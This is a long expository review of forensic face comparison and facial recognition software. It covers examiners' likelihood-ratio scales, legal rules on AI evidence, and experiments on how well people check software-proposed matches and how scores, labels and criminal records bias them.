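Professional bodies recommend that human examiners use morphological analysis, which compares the two faces feature by feature. The examiner looks at the general shape of the face, then at the shape, proportions and position of the nose, ears, mouth and other features, and at details such as wrinkles, moles, scars and tattoos. Differences may come from the lighting or the angle of the head, so the examiner must also consider how each image was taken. In the usual workflow, known as ACE-V, the examiner analyses the images, compares them and evaluates the result, and a colleague then verifies it.

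Some images are too poor for facial comparison. *Prioritising quality* graded images from 1 to 6, where 6 meant not at all suitable. All 130 images from analogue CCTV got a 6, as did 25 of the 100 from standard CCTV. None of the 95 images from eye-level cameras did. The highest and lowest grades were also good predictors of whether a comparison had been right or wrong. Camera height may therefore greatly affect what an examiner can later say about a person's identity.

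Examiners seldom have densities, so they report a phrase from a verbal scale. In ENFSI's proficiency tests, the scale has eleven steps, from "extremely strong support" for different people, through "inconclusive", to "extremely strong support" for the same person. Some organisations attach numbers to the phrases. The Association of Forensic Science Practitioners, for example, defines "strong support" as a likelihood ratio between 1,000 and 10,000.

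Aggadi and colleagues checked whether such numbers fit the phrases. They took examiners' answers from a large NIST study and from several proficiency tests, in which the organisers knew whether each pair of images showed the same person. They treated each answer as a position on a hidden scale of support and fitted a bell curve to the answers for each pair. They then added up the curves for the same-person pairs to get one density, and the curves for the different-person pairs to get a second. A pair's likelihood ratio is the first density divided by the second, measured at the centre of that pair's curve.

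| Source of the answers | Highest likelihood ratio for a same-person pair |
|---|---|
| NIST study | about 27 |
| ENFSI tests, 2018 and 2022 | about 50 |
| Ideal Innovations tests, 2021 to 2023 | 264 |
| Collaborative Testing Services test, 2024 | 506 |

None of these ratios reaches 1,000. For the pair with the highest ratio in the ENFSI tests, 32 of 60 examiners chose "extremely strong support", and 93 per cent chose a phrase that implied a ratio higher than 50. The ratios are low because examiners sometimes also gave supportive answers for pairs of different people.

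A statistical objection, which Morrison raised about earlier firearms work by Aggadi and colleagues, is that the model pools many examiners and may not represent any one of them. A very good examiner could deserve stronger words than the pooled examiners do. Aggadi and colleagues reply that they set out to test the scales, not individual examiners. They also accept that test images may differ from those in casework, and some of the tests were deliberately hard.

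The tests are also small. In the NIST study, 57 examiners judged eight pairs of different people, and those 456 answers are far too few to show directly that an answer is 10,000 times as common for same-person pairs. The low ratios therefore don't prove that a good facial comparison is weak evidence, but the examiners who use these phrases have no data for the numbers attached to them. More cautious guidance from the UK's Forensic Science Regulator suggests that ratios above 1,000 are unlikely when data are limited.

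### Whether anyone needs to understand the software

An examiner can at least point to an ear and explain what two images have in common, but nobody can explain a similarity score this way. Durán and colleagues contrast face-matching networks with the statistical software for DNA, in which every parameter has a known meaning. A network learns whatever patterns separate its training images, and these may be irrelevant to the task. In a well-known example, a program distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

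Durán and colleagues nevertheless think an expert can be justified in relying on such a network. On their view, called computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing a program's output if they have good grounds to think the process that produced it is reliable, even if nobody can explain how it works. For example, most people who take an umbrella because of a forecast know nothing about the equations behind it.

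The grounds must include more than accuracy. Technical grounds include tests on images like those in the case, sound calibration and well-made software. Scientific grounds concern whether the task is possible, and faces do carry information about identity. Social grounds include peer review, published standards, certified experts and acceptance by other scientists. Durán and colleagues expect experts to rely mainly on the technical grounds, and judges and juries to rely mainly on the social ones, which are easier for outsiders to check.

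In a 2016 study, Wu and Zhang claimed that an algorithm could tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces with about 90 per cent accuracy. The photographs of criminals came from law enforcement and the others came from the web, so the algorithm may have learned the difference between two kinds of photograph. No credible theory links facial features to crime, and the study had not gone through peer review. Even if the researchers had shown which facial features the algorithm used, their conclusion would still have been unfounded.

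Hefetz is much less comfortable with opaque systems. He argues that their complexity makes their conclusions harder to understand and contest, and that forensic AI lacks the independent validation and audits that would make up for this. Durán and colleagues, some of whom work at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, concede that a company may keep its training data secret, which removes some of the grounds for trust, and that there is no objective way to weigh the grounds that remain. They also mention that the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights may require explainable methods, and accept that their argument fails if it does.

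The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. Testing is a better way to show that a method usually works. The experts in the Mayfield case could compare the prints detail by detail, and they still agreed on the wrong man. But a defendant wants to know whether the method worked this time. A system that is right for 999 pairs in 1,000 may fail on the remaining one because both men wore the same cap, and an average error rate doesn't show such a failure.

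A lawyer can question much of this evidence without looking inside the network, because only the step from images to score is opaque. The conversion of the score into a likelihood ratio rests on two sets of reference pairs, which the defence can inspect. Its expert can ask whether those pairs included men in caps, whether the cameras were comparable and whether the laboratory allowed for a face search. The expert can also rerun the comparison with other pairs. The defence needs access to the software and the data to do any of this. If a company refuses, the case for relying on tests becomes much weaker, because the court has to take the company's word for them.

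### How courts treat machine output

In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires an expert's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Under the Supreme Court's *Daubert* ruling, judges can consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has passed peer review, whether standards govern its use and whether other scientists accept it. An examiner who relies on face-matching software has to meet these requirements for the software too.

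The difficulty arises when no expert testifies. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system without knowing how it works. Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply to that witness, so the committee proposed a new Rule 707, under which machine output offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's standard of reliability.

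The public could comment on the proposal from August 2025 to February 2026. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that prosecutors and others were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The Justice Department opposed the rule, arguing that existing rules already covered the problem, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The American Association for Justice worried that the rule would also apply to routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, as National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports.

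In May 2026 the committee decided not to move the rule forward, but it produced a new draft. The draft covers "artificial intelligence" evidence instead of "machine-generated" evidence, and requires a party to give notice before using it. The party would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

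The position on opaque systems in the note attached to the draft is fairly close to that of Durán and colleagues. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. But an expert can overcome this by describing how the developers trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. Under the note, judges should also consider whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether the opposing side and independent evaluators can get access to it. A company that refuses to let outsiders test its face-matching software would have difficulty meeting the access requirement.

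The draft may never become law. Invited experts at an October 2026 committee meeting had trouble distinguishing "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary software use, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported in November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, the rule is years away. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it could not take effect for more than three years.

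Ontario may act sooner. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that a committee there has proposed making parties who use AI evidence disclose which system they used and how its developers trained it. The proposal was awaiting the attorney general's approval in November 2026, but it covers only civil cases, so it would not help a man accused of theft.

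In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that American evidence rules mostly cope with AI, because experts already have to show that their tools are reliable. But he says no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. An officer who repeats a face search result without understanding the software raises much the same problem.

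## How well people check the faces a system proposes

Most face searches never reach a court, so an innocent man on a candidate list depends first on the reviewer to notice that he is not the man in the probe image.

The reviewer knows neither man, which makes the comparison harder. People recognise their friends even in bad photographs and tend to assume they would do as well with strangers. White and colleagues told Parliament that most people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces and think the task is easier than it is. According to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), the average person gets 10 to 30 per cent of such comparisons wrong, depending on the test, and some people barely do better than chance. Checking a candidate list is probably harder still, because it consists of lookalikes.

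### Passport staff and lists of eight faces

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports the first test of how well people check candidate lists like those in a working system. The Australian Passport Office was using Cognitec software to check whether applicants already held a passport under another name. The researchers used the same software to compare applicants' photographs with more than a million passport images, and kept the eight most similar strangers for each applicant. In half of the lists, they replaced the least similar stranger with the applicant's own previous passport photograph. They shuffled each list so that a face's position did not indicate how similar the software had rated it. Participants had 18 seconds per list to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not there, and each participant judged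 180 lists.

The 24 passport officers who reviewed such lists as part of their jobs were right 48.1 per cent of the time. A comparison group of 48 students and members of the public scored 47.6 per cent. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50 per cent but caught no frauds. Seven specialist examiners, some of whom gave evidence in court, scored 69.1 per cent.

The time limit was probably not the main problem, because in a first experiment without one, 36 students were right for 45.1 per cent of adult applicants and only 39 per cent of children. Ageing explains some of the errors, since an adult's two photographs were nearly ten years apart on average. But people also made many errors on lists that did not include the applicant, where ageing could not matter. The researchers blame the software's ability to find close lookalikes among so many faces. In an older experiment,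 where people rather than software chose the ten faces in each line-up from a much smaller set, the error rate was 30 per cent.

All the groups did slightly better with applicants who were not white, which supports this explanation. The result was unexpected because people usually find faces of other ethnicities harder to match. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had far more white faces to choose from and could probably find closer lookalikes for white applicants.

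The examiners picked a wrong face less often than everyone else, whether or not the applicant was on the list, and this is the error that matters most to an innocent person. When the applicant was on the list, they overlooked the right face about as often as everyone else. Because there were only seven examiners, the size of their advantage is uncertain.

Half of the lists contained the applicant, far more than in real work. The researchers cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. In laboratory studies of identity checks, people became worse at spotting mismatches when mismatches were rare. Reviewers in Scotland, where few searches produce a lead, may also miss more of the right faces than the passport staff did.

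Researchers have since used the same kind of list as a standard test. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) gave it to seven super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. The super-recognisers scored 76 per cent, against 46 per cent for students. The examiners scored 69 per cent, and their difference from the super-recognisers could be due to chance. People have also cited the figure of 50 per cent errors in policy debates, including White and colleagues in their evidence to Parliament. The figure comes from software now more than ten years old, but better software would not necessarily make the reviewer's job easier. Edakoth and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which newer algorithms made it harder.

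### False matches from current software

Edakoth and colleagues tested people on the mistakes of four current commercial algorithms. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds that gave false match rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million, which divided the similarity scores into three bands. From each band they took the three highest-scoring pairs of different people, so that volunteers would see the hardest cases. They added three pairs of images of the same person.

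Each of the 801 untrained volunteers judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm, using a seven-point scale from certain that the people were different to certain that they were the same. The volunteers did not see the software's decision or its score, either of which could have swayed them. They accepted 67 per cent of the same-person pairs. The table shows their results for the different-person pairs.

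| False match rates at the edges of the band | Different-person pairs accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The last two columns show separately how well volunteers can tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs and how willing they are to say "same person". Both measures assume that each pair gives a volunteer an impression of likeness, and that the volunteer says "same person" when that impression is strong enough. They also assume that the impressions from same-person pairs form one bell curve and those from different-person pairs form another, lower on the scale. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At zero, the volunteer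 can't tell the two kinds of pair apart. The response criterion, c, is the position of the volunteer's cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive value means that the volunteer leans towards "different people".

Both can be calculated from two percentages:

d′ = z(same-person pairs accepted) − z(different-person pairs accepted)

c = −½ × [z(same-person pairs accepted) + z(different-person pairs accepted)]

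Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For the loosest band, z(0.67) is 0.44 and z(0.085) is −1.37, which gives a d′ of 1.81 and a c of about 0.46. In the strictest band, the second z value rises to about −0.8 and d′ drops to 1.24.

Edakoth and colleagues interpret the fall in c as a weaker tendency to answer "different people" when the pairs were harder. But the volunteers saw pairs from all the bands mixed in random order, and the same-person pairs in the calculation were the same for every band, so the volunteers' cut-off may not have moved. Because c is measured from the midpoint between the same-person and different-person curves, it falls when the different-person curve shifts towards the same-person curve, even if the cut-off stays where it was.

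The curve shifts because a stricter threshold leaves only the closest lookalikes. The software and the volunteers use some of the same features, so they are more likely to mistake the same pairs for matches.

A strict threshold is still better overall. In a million comparisons between different people, a threshold with a false match rate of one in 1,000 lets through 1,000 pairs, and at these error rates the volunteers would accept about 88 of them. At one in 100,000, the software lets through ten pairs and the volunteers would accept two or three. The software's errors fall by a factor of 100, but the errors left after review fall by a factor of only 30 to 40. The paper's discussion wrongly says that detection of false matches "dropped by more than half"; it fell from 91.5 to 79 per cent.

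When one of these volunteers accepts a candidate, that is only modest evidence that he is the right man. The likelihood ratio is 0.67 / 0.085, or about 8, in the loosest band, and 0.67 / 0.21, or about 3, in the strictest. If a returned candidate has a 39 per cent chance of being the right man, as when one in ten of the people searched for is in the gallery and 17 per cent of the other searches return somebody, acceptance by a volunteer in the strictest band raises that chance to about 67 per cent, so about one accepted candidate in three would still be the wrong man.

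The 67 per cent figure for same-person pairs also means that the volunteers rejected a third of the correct matches. The software had scored all of these pairs higher than any of the different-person pairs, so on this small set a slightly higher threshold would have separated them without error. It would be wrong to read too much into this, because the researchers had picked the lowest-scoring same-person pairs above the strictest threshold, they counted "I am not sure" as "different people", and three-quarters of the pairs did show different people, which may have encouraged volunteers to reject the rest. Even so, an investigator should not assume that a rejected candidate was the wrong person.

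In the strictest band, the share of false matches that volunteers accepted also varied by algorithm, from about 17 per cent for two of them to 29 per cent for the worst, although all four algorithms had similar error rates themselves. Each algorithm contributed only three different-person pairs to a band, so another three might have changed the order. A police force that wants to compare products would need to repeat the test with many more pairs.

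### Examiners and algorithms on the same pairs

Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, gave 20 pairs of images to people with very different skills. Twelve pairs showed the same person and eight showed different people. The researchers chose pairs that had been hard for people, older algorithms or both. The face examiners worked in their own laboratories with their usual tools. They had three months to finish, as did the reviewers, super-recognisers and fingerprint examiners, but the students did the test in one session.

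The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

| Group or algorithm | Number of people | AUC (median for groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
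| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2016 | | 0.76 |
| Two algorithms from 2017 | | 0.85 and 0.96 |

Time and forensic habits alone cannot explain the examiners' score, because the fingerprint examiners had both and did much worse. The differences between examiners, reviewers and super-recognisers were not statistically significant. Job title is a poor guide to what a particular analyst can do, because scores varied a great deal within every group. Each of the three specialist groups included at least one person who scored below the median student, and every group except the students included someone who made no errors.

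Examiners seldom made highly confident errors. They gave the strongest "same person" rating to 0.9 per cent of different-person pairs, about four answers in all. They confidently judged 1.8 per cent of same-person pairs to be "different people".

The researchers then rescaled the algorithms' scores to the range of the human ratings, and averaged people's ratings with one another and with those scores. One examiner combined with the best algorithm had a median AUC of 1.0, which was better than two examiners together. Without an algorithm, it took four examiners to reach the same median. Combining an examiner with the 2015 algorithm brought no improvement. Combining them probably helps when both are accurate because people and algorithms make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

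A perfect median is less impressive on 20 pairs than it would be on 2,000. When NIST, which led the work, announced the results, it also noted that forensic laboratories did not combine examiners with algorithms in real casework and that the study had not tested the combination in that setting.

Later work has narrowed the finding. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, used the answers of 73 people, from students to examiners, who had each judged 84 pairs of faces for 30 seconds per pair. They averaged each person's ratings with the scores of one algorithm, which had an AUC of 0.947 on its own. The combination was more accurate than the better of the two only if the person and the algorithm were close in accuracy. On this test, a person needed an AUC of at least 0.855, which is 0.092 below the algorithm's. Adding the ratings of most people below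 that level made the result worse than the algorithm's alone. When the researchers added only the ratings of people who reached that level, and used the algorithm alone in place of the others, the average AUC was 0.969.

The limit of 0.092 comes from the same answers that were used to measure the benefit, and a second test gave a wider limit, so 0.092 should not be treated as a constant. The general pattern is better supported, because studies of doctors reading mammograms and skin images have also found it. To use this pattern, a laboratory has to know how accurate each of its analysts is.

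Algorithms have kept improving since 2018, but there is no reason to think people have. With good photographs, the best commercial products now rarely miss a genuine pair, even at a very strict threshold. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) call people "the weaker link", because algorithms alone do better than most people do with an algorithm's help. If the pattern from 2025 holds, fewer and fewer analysts will be accurate enough that averaging their judgements with the software's improves on the software alone.

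People can still be useful reviewers. Kokje and colleagues point out that good algorithms sometimes match two people of different sexes or races, a mistake that almost anyone could catch. In the 2018 and 2025 studies, people judged the faces independently and a formula combined the answers, whereas a police reviewer sees only what the software has selected and then makes the final decision. The gain from combining one examiner with one algorithm therefore isn't evidence that ordinary review works.

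### Small faces and real cases

A face from the shop's ceiling camera may be only a few dozen pixels wide. Merino and colleagues tested how well people match faces at such low resolution. They paired sharp police photographs with others that they had shrunk until the eyes were between 30 and 5 pixels apart, then enlarged for display. A hundred untrained people judged 320 pairs, with at most 15 seconds for each. The researchers scored certainty at 100 for a plain yes or no, 50 for "probably" and 0 for "unsure". They also ran the same pairs through ArcFace, a widely used face-matching method.

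| Pixels between the eyes | People's accuracy | People's average certainty | ArcFace's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3 | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0 | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0 | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7 | 26.6% |

The lowest figure for people is below what tossing a coin would give, probably because "unsure" counted as a wrong answer. It is more worrying that people's certainty hardly changed between 30 and 10 pixels, while their accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. A reviewer who feels sure about a tiny face may have no good reason to. People also spent less time on the smallest faces, perhaps because there was little detail to compare.

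At ten pixels the software was still right about 95 per cent of the time and people about half the time, so a quick human check would mostly have added errors. At five pixels neither was useful. Human review offers no protection at that resolution, so it is sensible to reject the image before anyone searches with it.

Specialists also struggle with poor images. Merino and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Norell and others in which 17 forensic experts compared studio photographs with surveillance stills. Their accuracy was 94 to 99 per cent with the best stills and 45 to 54 per cent with the worst. Unlike the untrained volunteers, the experts became noticeably less certain as the images got worse. This caution is useful because an examiner who answers "inconclusive" does not direct investigators to the wrong person.

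Shrunken police photographs are still easier to match than real CCTV images. The men in them faced the camera under even lighting, whereas a shop's recording may combine low resolution with compression, shadow, movement and a view from above. Nobody can work out the combined effect from tests that vary one of these at a time. In *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023) also question whether the reported advantage of software over people will hold for poor-quality images of small, partly hidden faces.

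Modest changes in the images can affect accuracy more than the choice of analyst. On the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which uses good photographs of each person taken in a single session, 300 untrained people were right 89.9 per cent of the time. On the Kent test, which pairs a passport-style photograph with a less controlled one taken months earlier or later, 60 untrained people were right 66 per cent of the time. If a laboratory reports its staff's scores on a test like the Glasgow one, an investigator can infer very little about how they would do with a CCTV still.

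Results from untrained volunteers can underestimate or overestimate how well professionals check faces. Volunteers usually spend a few seconds on each pair, unaided, so their results underrate an examiner who has days and proper tools. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face* (Noyes, 2025) reports that 61 examiners and 39 professional teams also outperformed controls when one of the two faces was masked. But volunteers in a short experiment are also fresher than a reviewer who has just gone through 40 lists without finding anyone, and nobody is pressing them for a lead. The passport study suggests that experienced reviewers may do no better than volunteers, so it would be unwise to assume that police reviewers do.

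### Selecting able people and training them

Experience does not seem to produce good reviewers. The officers in the 2015 passport study had worked there for between two months and 26 years, and their length of service was unrelated to their accuracy. Scores among all the passport staff, including the examiners, ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports an earlier study in which officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed someone else. Some officers were very accurate, but this was unrelated to how long they had worked or trained.

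According to White and colleagues, the ability to match faces is stable, largely genetic and unrelated to general intelligence. They told Parliament that some training methods help in the laboratory, but that choosing able people brings much larger gains. Commercial courses are often ineffective, even when trainees praise them. A force could therefore probably gain more by testing its staff and having the best of them review the faces a system proposes than by sending everyone on a course.

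Training may still help if it teaches the right things. Edakoth and colleagues cite work in which inexperienced people became more accurate after learning to concentrate on particular facial features. Feedback on answers and working with a colleague have also helped in experiments. The seven examiners in Australia had plenty of feedback and work with colleagues, and the passport office had not formally selected them for their ability. But people who are bad at the work may leave it, so the examiners' high scores could reflect talent, training or both. It is also unclear what examiners do differently. According to NIST's *Spotlight* (2023), its researchers are still trying to find out which facial features examiners consider most important.

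Super-recognisers are the obvious people to select. Towler and colleagues also gave 37 of them a difficult ENFSI proficiency test, and they were about as accurate as forensic examiners. But in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found that examiners used the whole of a seven-point scale and agreed with one another more, while super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident ends. In the 2018 study, super-recognisers were also more likely than examiners to say confidently that two images of one person showed different people. These differences matter more for evidence in court than for producing a lead, because a witness also has to justify the strength of their opinion.

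Bate, Portch and Mestry (2021) found in *When two fields collide* that researchers define and identify super-recognisers inconsistently. A police force that advertises a team of super-recognisers may have chosen them by testing their memory for faces, which is a different skill from comparing two photographs on a screen. It is better to test people on the job they will do. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018) did this with two versions of the passport task, each built from 80 applications, to find out which staff should review candidate lists.

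A single short test of this kind can expose a very poor analyst but can't reliably separate a fair one from a good one. On a test of 20 pairs, someone who is right 80 per cent of the time in the long run will usually score between 13 and 19, and someone who is right 90 per cent of the time will usually score between 16 and 20. With 180 lists, as in the passport study, the score of someone who is right 80 per cent of the time would usually fall within about six percentage points of that figure.

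Even a long test has a drawback, because people know they are taking it. Forces can't simply count reviewers' mistakes in real cases, because often nobody learns who was in the probe image. White and colleagues suggest slipping known matches into the lists that staff review in their daily work. Reviewers would then see them among ordinary searches, about as rarely as real matches, including at the end of a long shift. A force could also add searches for people it knows are not in the gallery, to measure how often its reviewers pass an innocent person's photograph to an investigator.

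## How scores and case information sway the analyst

The volunteers who checked false matches from commercial software saw only two faces, but a police reviewer often sees more. The top candidate for the man at the till has a score of 0.91 beside his photograph, and the screen may also show a conviction for theft. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) note in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that many systems display both kinds of information.

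The software's score can cause automation bias, which means giving a system's output more weight than its reliability warrants. A reviewer might accept a weak likeness because the software scored it highly. A candidate's criminal conviction can cause contextual bias, which means letting case information influence a comparison it has no bearing on. A reviewer who knows that the candidate was convicted of theft might see the faces as more alike.

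The man's theft conviction is relevant to whether he stole the money, but not to whether his face is the one in the still. If it affects the reviewer's opinion of the match, the investigator will probably count it twice. Suppose the odds that he is the thief are 1 to 10 before considering his record or his face, the record has a likelihood ratio of 3, and an opinion based only on the faces has a likelihood ratio of 8. Together they raise the odds to 24 to 10, a probability of about 71 per cent. If the reviewer's opinion already includes the record and the investigator adds it again, the odds rise to 72 to 10, or about 88 per cent, without any new evidence.

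### Random scores and random criminal records

Stewart and Kukucka tested for both biases in 149 American adults recruited online, who presumably had no training in comparing faces. Each participant acted as an examiner in two simulated searches. The probe images were surveillance pictures of suspects from real cases. For each one, the researchers found three similar-looking people on the web, who were presumably innocent, so the right answer was always "none of them".

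In one search, all the men were white, the crime was armed robbery, and the three candidates had scores of 98, 90 and 84 out of 100. In the other, all the men were black and the crime was robbery. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one had already been in prison when the robbery happened, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. The researchers assigned the scores and the biographies at random. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much each candidate looked like the person in the probe image, and then chose one as the culprit or chose nobody.

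| Information attached to the candidate | Average similarity rating | Share of those who picked someone |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

A high score made a face look more like the culprit's, but it didn't affect whom people picked. The 110 people who chose a culprit in that search split almost evenly among the three candidates. In the other search, the ratings differed less between the three biographies, and the overall difference narrowly missed statistical significance. But 43 of the 84 people who picked someone chose the man with the convictions.

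This doesn't prove that a criminal record sways people more than a score does. Most participants were white, people find faces of another race harder to compare, and harder comparisons are more open to bias, so Stewart and Kukucka can't tell whether the difference came from the kind of information or from the race of the men. Participants were also asked who had committed the crime, and a criminal record is relevant to that. A participant who thought all three men were equally poor matches might reasonably have picked the convicted robber.

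The similarity ratings are better evidence of bias, because a conviction has no bearing on how much two faces look alike. The man with the convictions got a significantly higher rating than the man from the Coast Guard. The scores had a larger effect on the ratings, but the candidate with a score of 98 always came first on the page and the one with 84 always came last, so the order may have caused part of that effect. A ranked candidate list has the same problem because it puts the highest score at the top.

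Twenty-two people picked the man who had been in prison during the robbery. The researchers suspect that some of them noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates. Few participants seem to have read closely. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes when asked to sort six statements about the candidates into true and false.

Stewart and Kukucka think the experiment probably understates the biases, since inattentive participants tend to weaken an effect and real searches return longer lists with closer lookalikes. But examiners tend to be more cautious than untrained people. The culprit was never among the candidates, so the experiment can't show how often a score helps someone find the right person.

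### Labels that say "same person"

Some systems also display a decision. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested the effect in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They asked 376 volunteers to compare 12 difficult pairs of faces and excluded the answers of 33 who had misjudged pairs of celebrities. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a green "same person" label or an orange "different people" label with each pair, and were told that either a computer or a human had made the decision. Each pair had one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the other half, so the labels carried no information.

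| Label | Different-person pairs accepted | Same-person pairs accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

Because the pairs were identical under both labels, the change in c reflects a real change in how much likeness the volunteers required before answering "same person". Their ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones did not change significantly. In the middle of the seven-point scale, the labels moved answers by a full step, for example from "I am not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces showed the same person.

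An innocent lookalike was about one and a half times as likely to be accepted under a "same person" label as under the opposite label. The difference between a "same person" label and no label is less certain because the margins of error overlap, but it matters more for police work, where every face on a candidate list comes with something like a "same person" label.

The volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications more than a computer's, but labels from either source swayed them equally. That is a reason not to tell a second analyst what the first one decided.

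Telling people to ignore a label doesn't solve the problem. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* describes an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which correct labels raised volunteers' accuracy and wrong ones lowered it, even when the volunteers were told to ignore them. After a round in which every label was correct, the volunteers relied on the labels more and made more errors when a label was wrong. After weeks with reliable software, a reviewer may well become less careful in the same way.

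Poor images probably make this worse. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that, as their title states, *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. A mask hides part of the face, as a cap or a bad camera angle does in shop footage, so the reviewer has less of the face to check the software's answer against.

### When the system is usually right

The labels in Howard's experiment were right half the time, far less often than good software. Carragher and Hancock (2022) used more realistic figures in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. Their volunteers judged 84 pairs of good photographs alone, then another 84 with a system's answer of "same" or "different". The researchers truthfully told them that the system would be right 97.6 per cent of the time, which meant two errors in 84 pairs.

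With the system's help, accuracy rose from about 75 to 83 per cent. Someone who copied the system's answers would have made two errors, but the volunteers made about 14 on average. At least 12 of these must have come from overruling the system when it was right. The volunteers also did not reliably catch the system's errors. On the pairs it got wrong, their accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points when the photographs showed the same person and 15 when they showed different people. These two figures come from only four pairs, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

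People also missed some of the system's errors on easy faces. In another of their five experiments, Carragher and Hancock had the system give wrong answers on pairs that roughly 90% or more of people had judged correctly without help, and accuracy on those pairs fell. This weakens the case for relying on a reviewer to catch the system's obvious mistakes, although many reviewers will catch them.

A poor system did less harm than the researchers expected. When it was right only 55 per cent of the time, the volunteers did about as well with it as without it, even if they had heard only that it would be right on "most" pairs. They seem to have noticed that its answers were often wrong.

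People's beliefs about a system's accuracy also affect how much its errors mislead them. Kokje and colleagues gave 94 participants the same software but described it as 95 per cent accurate, 70 per cent accurate, or of unknown accuracy. Its true accuracy was always about 93 per cent. The software's wrong answers reduced participants' accuracy most when they thought it was 95 per cent accurate. A police force that tells reviewers its software is highly accurate may therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch.

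In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, people would have done better by following the accurate system more often, so it seems odd to call their behavior automation bias. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* also reports that people who trusted automation more gained more from its help, and that a fairly skilled subgroup did better than the system alone.

But half of Carragher and Hancock's pairs showed the same person, whereas a police search often returns only lookalikes. A reviewer should therefore trust a match suggested by a search much less than the volunteers could safely trust their system, which was right on 97.6 per cent of pairs.

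### List order and professional examiners

All of these volunteers were untrained. Some of the best evidence about professionals comes from fingerprint examiners, who also work from ranked lists of close lookalikes. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 study by Dror and colleagues that ran searches of unknown fingerprints and shuffled the results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top of the list and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was the right one.

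Case information affects fingerprint examiners as well. In a 2006 study by Dror and Charlton, also cited by Stewart and Kukucka, examiners looked again at prints they had judged before. This time, the researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17 per cent of their earlier judgments.

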